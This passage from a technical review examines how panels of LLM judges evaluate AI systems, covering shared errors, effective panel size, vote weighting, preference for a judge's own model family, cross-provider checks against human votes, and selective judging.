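2. Ask every judge about every pair in both orders, and reduce its two verdicts to one vote with the same tie rule for all judges. Five judges then cast five votes, not ten.
3. Count the votes and record the majority verdict.
4. Where there is no majority, apply a rule fixed in advance, such as recording a tie, averaging the votes, or asking a further judge or a person. Keep the full vote count for every pair.

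The evaluator also has to decide whether a judge's tie counts as a vote for "tie" or as an abstention, which drops that judge from the count. The choice can change the result for a panel of five:

| Votes | Ties count as votes | Ties count as abstentions | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 2 ties | A wins | A wins 3–0 | 0.8 |
| 2 A, 3 ties | tie wins | A wins 2–0 | 0.7 |
| 2 A, 1 B, 2 ties | A and tie level | A wins 2–1 | 0.6 |
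| 2 A, 2 B, 1 tie | A and B level | level at 2–2 | 0.5 |

A declared tie should count as a vote, but an assigned tie is closer to an abstention because the judge gave no consistent verdict. Abstentions can leave the decision to one or two judges, so the evaluator should require a minimum number of votes, such as three out of five.

An odd number of judges prevents a tied vote only if every judge has to pick one of two options. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, formed panels from 32 judges on tasks with two or three possible labels. Panels of five or seven had tied votes on 0% to 1.3% of items on average, and panels of four or eight on 2.1% to 12.3%. Pairwise panels will have more tied votes if judges can abstain, because one abstention leaves an odd panel with an even number of votes.

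### What independent judges would achieve

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If judges err independently and each is right on 70% of pairs, a majority vote of three would be right on 78.4% of pairs, a vote of five on 83.7% and a vote of nine on 90.1%. Four judges would split 2–2 on 26% of pairs, and if a coin toss settled those ties, they would be no more accurate than three. This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

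Shared errors limit how much a panel can improve accuracy. Suppose a misleading feature causes every judge to choose wrongly on 20% of pairs, and on the rest each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right on 70% of all pairs, and a majority of three is right on 76.6%. Adding more judges cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

### The original proposal

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing the usual single large judge, GPT-4, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In one set of tests, the judges marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. The panel's majority vote agreed with human markers more closely than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.763 against 0.627 on Natural Questions, 0.906 against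 0.841 on TriviaQA, and 0.867 against 0.830 on HotpotQA. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

Verga and colleagues ran a second test on pairwise comparisons from Arena-Hard. The three judges chose from a five-level scale and often had no clear majority, so the researchers averaged their scores. The panel's ranking of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's.

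Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. All of these models are now old, and three judges are too few to show how the benefit grows with panel size.

### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main tasks were language inference rather than pairwise judgements of responses. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority of 100 human labels per item as the correct answer.

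To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average correlation, $\bar{\phi}$, gives the effective number of judges. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\left(1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\right)}{k}.$$

For $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

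$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

With the same average correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). Groups of five drawn from the nine were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent, using each judge's separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The table includes a check on RewardBench, a pairwise preference benchmark with known correct answers.

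| Dataset | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the effective number on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

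An effective number of nine is too high a standard, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli ran the same calculation on simulated human panels, drawing ten labels per item independently from the human answers, and got 4.0 to 5.8. Difficulty alone therefore reduces the effective number for ten human votes to about five, and the LLM panels scored roughly half that.

Some of the shared errors on MNLI are also debatable. All nine judges missed the most common human label on 51 items, but on 22 of those, no label had support from half the annotators. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

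RewardBench is the closest test to pairwise evaluation, but Kohli showed each pair in only one random order. All nine judges somewhat favoured the first response, which may explain part of the correlation. Showing each pair in both orders would reduce this effect.

Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with 32 judges on samples from the same three datasets and got 1.97 to 2.23. On a set of online comments that judges labelled as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.68. The 32 judges were worth more, 2.3 to 3.8 human labels, when the aim was to reproduce the proportions of human answers instead of the majority answer. In both cases, adding many more judges helped little.

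### Why different families make the same mistakes

In Kohli's data, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors on MNLI each combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (a correlation of 0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, each had a correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the cross-family average of 0.39. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. On RewardBench, the excess of shared errors within families was clearer, so family may matter more for preferences, but two pairs are weak evidence.

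Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a likely reason in a much larger set of models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they often gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An evaluator who picks the strongest model from each company may therefore get judges that make similar mistakes.

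These models were answering questions, not judging responses, but the overlap also affects judging when a judge relies on its own answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge because wrong answers that matched the judge's own were marked correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why a different family may help only a little. If two judges are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

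$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 13.0% of pairs. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this shared error rate to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each judge's error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%.

The two correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using linear probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. On average, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false statements when the models came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them.

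If the evaluator has labelled pairs, it is better to select judges by how little their errors overlap. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and more diverse in its errors. These panels replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

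### Beating the average judge but not the best

Verga and colleagues recommend panels, but Kohli found that a panel at best matched its strongest member. These results are compatible because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best. For example, if three judges make independent errors and are right on 80%, 60% and 60% of pairs, their average accuracy is 66.7% and their majority vote is right on 74.4% of pairs, which is still below the best judge's 80%. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average judge was right on 67.5% of items, the panel on 72.0% and the best judge on 71.8%.

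Kohli attributes the difference to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average judge, but they also reported each member's results. The panel beat all three members on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the Arena ranking, but its kappa was only 0.014 higher than the best member's on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, its kappa was 0.006 lower than Haiku's. Their panel was therefore about as good as its best member on these three question sets. Kohli's panel was also about as good as its best member on MNLI, but 6.5 points worse on SNLI.

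An evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's nine judges on SNLI and RewardBench but third on MNLI, behind Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. A panel is a sensible precaution against choosing a poor judge when there are no labels. If labels are available, the evaluator should test each member separately and use the panel only if it outperforms its best member.

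Labels can also be used to train a judge for the task. On *LLMAdBench*, where judges predict which placement of an advertisement people prefer, a Qwen3-8B model trained on human comparisons was significantly more accurate than the majority vote of eight much larger models.

### Weighting the votes

A plain majority gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. If errors are independent and judge $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, the best weight for its vote is

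$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Judges that are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time get weights of 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41. The first judge outvotes the other two combined, which raises the panel's accuracy from 74.4% to 80%. A judge that is right exactly half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other response. An alternative is to weight judges by their fitted sensitivity in a Bradley–Terry model that includes a position term.

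Estimating $p_k$ normally requires labelled pairs. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979 to combine doctors' assessments of patients, estimates it from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each judge gives each verdict when the provisional answer is A, B or a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every pair, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable.
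4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known. If three of five judges favour longer responses, their errors are correlated and they will often form the majority. The method will then overestimate their accuracy and give the other two lower ratings.

Kohli found that neither approach recovered much of the shortfall. Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench, and raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. That gain, 11% of the shortfall, was the largest from any method with stable results. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items never added more than 0.2 points. A method that also used the correlations between judges recovered 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

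Kohli's data don't support the paper's broad conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors. Giving all the weight to the best single judge would have recovered 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The methods Kohli tested spread weight across judges of similar accuracy, which leaves the result close to a majority vote. Labels can be more useful for choosing one judge than for weighting all nine.

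### Modelling what the judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from confounders, the other things that influence several judges at once. If many judges reward length, for example, their scores will rise and fall together because of length as well as quality. The method uses the correlations among the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from the effect of hidden factors common to many. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders.

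CARE has two versions, neither of which needs labels. CARE-SVD weights each judge by its connection to the quality factor. CARE-Tensor divides the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses the patterns across all three to estimate the probability that each response is better. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on five sets of human preferences.

| Data | Majority | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
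|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on every set, by 3 to 21 points, a much larger gain than Kohli's reweighting achieved. But Zhao and colleagues used a very different panel of 11 to 20 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its majority vote was close to chance on Chatbot Arena, so there was more room to improve. The judges also gave graded preferences from −3 to 3, which hold more information than a vote. Simply averaging those grades raised accuracy on the summaries from 60.0% to 68.3%. Kohli expects confounder models to face the same limit as other weighting schemes but did not test one on the nine larger judges.

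The main risk is that the strongest shared factor may not be quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small human-rated set to check what each factor represents. Human ratings would also help in choosing a version of the method, since CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the five datasets.

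### Keeping or dropping weak judges

When labelled pairs are available, the simplest way to improve a panel is to drop the weak judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested this on benchmarks with known correct answers, using half of each benchmark to rate the judges and the other half to test the panel. On JudgeBench, where the original judges' accuracy ranged from 54% to 84%, a majority vote of 38 judges was right on 70.4% of pairs. Weighting all 38 by log-odds raised this to 73.9%, and keeping only the best three raised it to 80.3%. On RewardBench, with 104 judges, the corresponding figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%.

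Li nevertheless advises keeping every judge when the aim is a reliable probability that a verdict is correct. In theory, an extra judge can't make an ideal estimate worse, because the evaluator can learn to ignore or reverse its votes. When a weak judge disagrees, that may also be a sign that the pair is difficult. After calibration, which adjusts the panel's probabilities to match the labelled data, the full JudgeBench panel had a log loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best five judges.

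Those losses look implausibly low. A log loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the correct response a probability of about 98%, although it had been right on only 74% of pairs before calibration. Li reports accuracy above 99% after calibration with about 100 labelled pairs. Calibration mostly preserves the pairs' order from least to most certain, so it should not improve accuracy that much. Until another team reproduces the result, the accuracy figures from before calibration are a safer guide, and they support using a small panel of strong judges.

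### What split and unanimous votes reveal

The size of the majority is informative even when the panel is no better than one judge. Kohli's MNLI results show how the panel's accuracy fell as its votes became more divided:

| Vote | Items | Panel accuracy | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
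| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the other 111 items, the judges' votes covered all three labels. When the judges disagreed at all, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. A split vote, even with a single dissent, is therefore a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong. It is less useful for predicting whether people would disagree, since the correlation between panel and human disagreement was only 0.30.

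Unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears. Nine independent judges with these error rates would almost never agree on a wrong label, but the panel was wrong on 29 of the 319 items where it was unanimous. This matters most when an evaluator uses unanimity as a safeguard. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), for example, tests panels that accept database code only if every judge approves it. Such a rule filters out errors that only some of the judges make, but errors shared by the whole panel still get through.

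Swapping the order of the responses exposes some shared errors without any labels. If two judges both pick the first response in both orders, each must be wrong at least once, provided one response is better. Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar check using pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model had also rejected the true statement, so the check could not show that both were wrong.

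LLM judges can also share a preference for some feature of the responses. In *LLMAdBench*, people liked an unlabelled advertisement best when it came late in a chatbot's reply but before the end, while seven of the eight LLM judges preferred it at the very end. These seven shared the same wrong overall preference even though agreement among all eight on individual pairs was low (average kappa about 0.4). Adding judges with that preference would make the panel look more certain without making it more accurate, so the evaluator needs human labels on some of the unanimous pairs as well as the split ones.

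## Checking a ranking with a judge from another provider

Evaluators who have no human labels often check a ranking by running the same comparisons again with a judge from another provider. As with a panel, they hope that judges from different companies have different weaknesses. But the judges only have to agree on which system is better overall, not on each pair of responses. A strict version of the check has four steps:

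1. The first judge compares systems X and Y on a set of prompts in both orders, and the evaluator records contradictory verdicts as ties.
2. The evaluator calculates X's win rate and its standard error, and draws a conclusion only if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
3. A judge from another provider repeats the comparison on the same responses.
4. The evaluator keeps the conclusion if both judges reach it and otherwise reports the comparison as unresolved.

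With 120 prompts and no ties, X's win rate has to be above about 59% or below 41% to count as a conclusion.

Published checks are often less strict. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, re-scored its answers with two other judges and found that its main ranking barely changed. One of those judges, GPT-5.6-sol, came from the same company as the original judge, GPT-5.4-mini, so comparing their scores could not reveal a preference the two models share.

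### A preregistered test against human votes

Han and Kim tested the strict version on comparisons that people had already voted on. They preregistered the sample, prompt, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the verdicts they analysed. They drew the 4,000 comparisons from a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. They kept conversations in which the user asked a single question and picked a winner. The sample covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs, with about 120 comparisons per pair.

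Five models judged every comparison in both orders: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. The replication test used only the cheap models, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, so that differences between providers would not be confused with differences in model size.

The judges' median kappa with the human votes was 0.22. Their rankings varied much more than their kappas. Haiku and Flash-Lite each put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in a different order from the voters, Opus and Sonnet each did so for 6 pairs, and Luna did so for 15.

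Han and Kim departed from their plan in two main ways, both after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. They dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model from a fourth organisation, because they had not opened a hosting account for it. They also changed how a majority vote of the judges treats ties, which affected none of the hypotheses. Dropping the judge matters more, because a fourth cheap model would have doubled the cross-provider pairings from three to six.

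### Where the gain came from

Human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of the 33 pairs of systems. For each judge or pair of judges, the table shows how many of those 23 comparisons led to a conclusion and how many of the conclusions matched the human one.

| Source | Conclusions | Matching the human result |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
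| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Sonnet | 19 | 17 |
| Opus | 17 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 21 | 20 |

Precision is the share of conclusions that match the human result. It averaged 0.80 for the three cheap judges on their own and 0.90 for the three pairings, which supports the hypothesis that replication improves precision. But the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't improve precision, because both reached the same 23 conclusions, including one that was wrong.

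The value of the check therefore depends on which judge the evaluator started with. Adding Haiku to Luna would remove six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and none of its seven right ones. Adding Luna to Haiku would remove 15 of Haiku's right conclusions and keep its one wrong conclusion.

The 95% interval for the gain, 5 to 19 points, comes from resampling the comparisons with the same three judges, so it doesn't show how the gain would change with a different set of three. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a low level of reasoning, so Luna's poor results may be due to that setting and not the model. In that case, the check was still useful because it caught a badly configured judge.

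### What the evaluator sees without human labels

An evaluator with no human labels would notice that Haiku and Luna rarely reach the same conclusion, which is a good reason to suspect at least one of them but does not show which. Order consistency does not help much either. Luna was consistent on 78.5% of comparisons and Haiku on 83.0%, a small difference given how far apart they are in accuracy. Opus was the most consistent, at 89.4%, but its ranking was further from the voters' than Haiku's.

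High agreement is also ambiguous. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed because both usually matched the voters, but two judges with the same bias would agree just as often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of judges of text in Indian languages, suggests that models trained on overlapping text with similar methods may miss the same things that people care about.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models judged ten systems, with ten runs of each comparison at temperature 0. Ayyagari then checked 15 orderings that seemed likely in advance, based mostly on the systems' generations, product tiers and places on public leaderboards. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight did so with every judge.

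Those counts are strict because an ordering fails if even one run out of ten contradicts it. If we instead go by the majority of each judge's runs, 10 of the 15 orderings hold for every judge. The study had no human votes, so it cannot show whether the failed orderings or the judges were wrong.

On two of the 15, both from AlpacaEval, all three judges with complete data contradicted the expected result. They ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above Qwen3-235B, and Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5. Ayyagari found that the first result held after a correction for response length but the second did not. An evaluator who checked the rankings with a second provider's judge would have accepted both, because that check cannot remove a preference for length that both providers' judges share.

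Whether two judges share a provider is also a poor predictor of how closely their rankings will agree. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tau of 0.78.

### How many verdicts each judge needed

Han and Kim also measured how many comparisons it takes to get a stable answer. For each pair of systems, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and counted how many favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. They defined the requirement as the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favoured that system. The table covers the 23 pairs whose human win rate was at least 10 points from 50%.

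| Source | 25 enough | 50 needed | 100 needed | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

A standard approximation explains the pattern. If a judge gives the better system a win rate of $w$, and its score on a single comparison has standard deviation $s$, it needs about

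$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons for a 95% chance of favouring that system. With no ties, that is about 65 comparisons at a win rate of 60%, 14 at 70% and 1,700 at 52%. If the judge's win rate for the better system is below 50%, no number is enough.

Luna's 16 failures must therefore be pairs on which it favoured the wrong system or showed almost no preference. More verdicts could eventually settle some of the near-ties but would not correct the other failures. This fits a theoretical limit on how many human labels a biased judge can save.

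Haiku and Flash-Lite, by contrast, often needed fewer verdicts than human votes. Han and Kim attribute this to individual human votes being noisier than these judges' verdicts. They had predicted that a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as human votes, and four of the five judges met that standard. But the test used the median pair, so Opus passed even though its verdicts never settled for 8 of the 23 pairs.

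Choosing a stronger judge was not a reliable fix, as Opus and Sonnet did worse than the smaller Haiku. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena's voters do, but Han and Kim did not test that explanation. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that upgrades often bring little improvement. They tried successively larger Qwen3 judges, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved the judge.

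### Shared errors or noisy votes

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner on 2,351 comparisons. All three contradicted the human vote on 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with voters had been independent. The gap could come from a bias the judges share or from atypical votes, since each comparison had only one user's vote. If that user picked the response most readers would reject, three good judges would all disagree with the vote.

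Two very different explanations fit the figures about equally well:

- The judges share no bias. Each one independently picks the response most readers would reject 15% of the time, and the voter does so 25% of the time. All three judges then contradict the vote on about 16% of comparisons, against 3.4% under independence.
- The voter always picks the response most readers prefer. The judges all make the same mistake on 15% of comparisons, and on the rest each errs independently 21% of the time. The results are again about 16% and 3.5%.

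Collecting several votes on each comparison would separate one voter's quirks from a bias shared by the judges, because only the quirks average out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that grade against written criteria. Errors were correlated across vendors and even across two kinds of judge, but the data could not distinguish disagreement among the human raters from other causes, such as similar training.

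Han and Kim think voter noise explains a substantial part of their result. When Han and Kim combined the votes for each pair of systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Three-way disagreements were also rarer where the voters had a clearer preference.

An analysis by Arena suggests that shared bias matters too. Han and Kim report that Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, and the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If the judges had always chosen what most readers prefer, voters would have gone against the majority on 39% of these comparisons. That much disagreement would be surprising on comparisons clear enough for twelve judges to agree on, so the judges probably share some preferences that voters do not.

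### How to measure preference for a judge's own family

The same analysis by Arena found that most judges favour their own responses and those of related models. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may really be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer responses from related models, using four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own responses, so the study did not measure self-preference.

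The obvious way to check whether a judge favors its own model family is to compare the scores it gives to different families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses an average score of 62.0% and the other families 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi responses 49.7% and the others 50.1%. On this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks neutral.

But the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4% on average, and Yi poorly, at 42.1%. Each of these two families therefore got 7.6 points more from its own judge than from the others. In symbols, let $P(j,c)$ be the average score that judge family $j$ gives to family $c$:

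$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is how well family $c$ does with all the judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is what judge $j$ adds or subtracts. With four families, comparing the scores within one judge gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes quality with preference. Comparing different judges' scores for the same family gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which leaves quality out.

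By this better measure, all four judges favoured their own model families, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma, an average of 6.7. Adjusting for response length, quality and similarity of style barely changed the effect, and adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs also made little difference. If all four judges overrated Qwen equally, though, the measure would still count the excess as quality.

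Judges may prefer responses from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to each judge, and found that judges gave words from their own family about twice the probability they gave words from other families. Including predictability in the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. However, the same features could make a response both easier to predict and better in the judge's view, so this doesn't prove that judges favour text because it is familiar.

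The tie rule hides some of the preference because a pair counts as a tie, and adds nothing to the measured preference, when a judge names different winners in the two orders. This happened on 55.4% of pairs. The average preference on the remaining pairs was 21.1 points, but some judges contributed more of those pairs than others, so the figure is not a corrected estimate. Gemma reversed its choice on 78.8% of pairs. Random variation around a steady preference cannot produce a rate above 50%, so position must often have determined its choice.

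### Family preference in Han and Kim's judges

Han and Kim could use the human votes as a reference. The table shows how many more or fewer points each judge gave a provider's systems than the voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Sonnet | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
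| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite rated their own provider's systems higher than the voters did, but Haiku and Luna rated theirs lower. Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic's systems, so a judge from another company is not necessarily neutral. Comparing judges on the same systems, as Awuni and colleagues recommend, further weakens the case that judges prefer their own provider's systems. The three Anthropic judges favoured Anthropic's systems by an average of 2 points, while the other two judges favoured them by an average of 7.

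Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies but have almost the same preferences. These preferences also match the voters' ranking, which put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Exaggerating differences that voters saw would help the two judges reproduce the human ranking with few verdicts. Their shared preferences also make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, because both could have reached the same wrong conclusion if the voters had slightly preferred Anthropic's systems.

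Some evaluations show little family preference. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security breaches, judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI graded the agents' work against a shared set of criteria. The judges differed in strictness, but none noticeably favoured its own family, and the ranking was unaffected. A security expert also scored a sample of 60 grading points, and 98% of the expert's scores were within one point of the judges' scores. Judges may rely less on taste when they grade against specific criteria than when they choose the better response, although Awuni and colleagues cite other work that found family preference under such criteria too.

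### Choosing the judges

The simplest way to avoid family preference is to stop judges from assessing systems from their own provider. This is often impractical because the same few companies make many of the leading judges and systems. In Han and Kim's study, this rule would have removed 31% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. The rule also would not have affected Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems.

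A balanced panel is usually easier. If X and Y each have one relative among the judges, the two preferences partly offset each other, but a panel with only X's relative favours X. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of all four families with judges related to just one of the two systems, and the winner changed on 18.5% of pairs. That figure overstates the effect of family preference because some of the changes were ordinary disagreement between judges. Even with a balanced panel, the evaluator should publish the ranking with each judge left out in turn. In Ayyagari's study, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This might be family preference, or the judges may have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit.

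*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a closely related model. A judge on the panel can therefore favour a system from an unrelated company, and the evaluator may have no way of knowing about the connection.

Even a small set of human labels can show which judge to trust when two disagree, and whether they are right when they agree. The labels should come from the task the judge will be used for, because Norman and colleagues found that the ranking of the judges they tested changed greatly from one benchmark to another.

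## Accepting, abstaining and escalating with a bound on errors

Human labels can also show which of a judge's verdicts are safe to use. In selective judging, the evaluator gives each verdict an uncertainty score and accepts those that score below a threshold. For the rest, the evaluator abstains and passes the pair to a stronger judge or a person. To set the threshold, the evaluator picks a tolerable error rate for accepted verdicts, such as 10%, and uses a calibration set of human-labelled comparisons to find how high the threshold can be without exceeding that rate.

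Suppose a judge is wrong on 250 of 1,000 pairs, and only 50 of those errors are among its 500 most certain verdicts. Accepting those 500 verdicts gives an error rate of 10% at 50% coverage. The other 500 contain 200 errors and need further review. If errors were equally common at every level of certainty, the error rate would be 25% at any threshold, so the method depends on how well the certainty score separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

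### Signals of uncertainty

Researchers have mostly tried four signals for a single pair:

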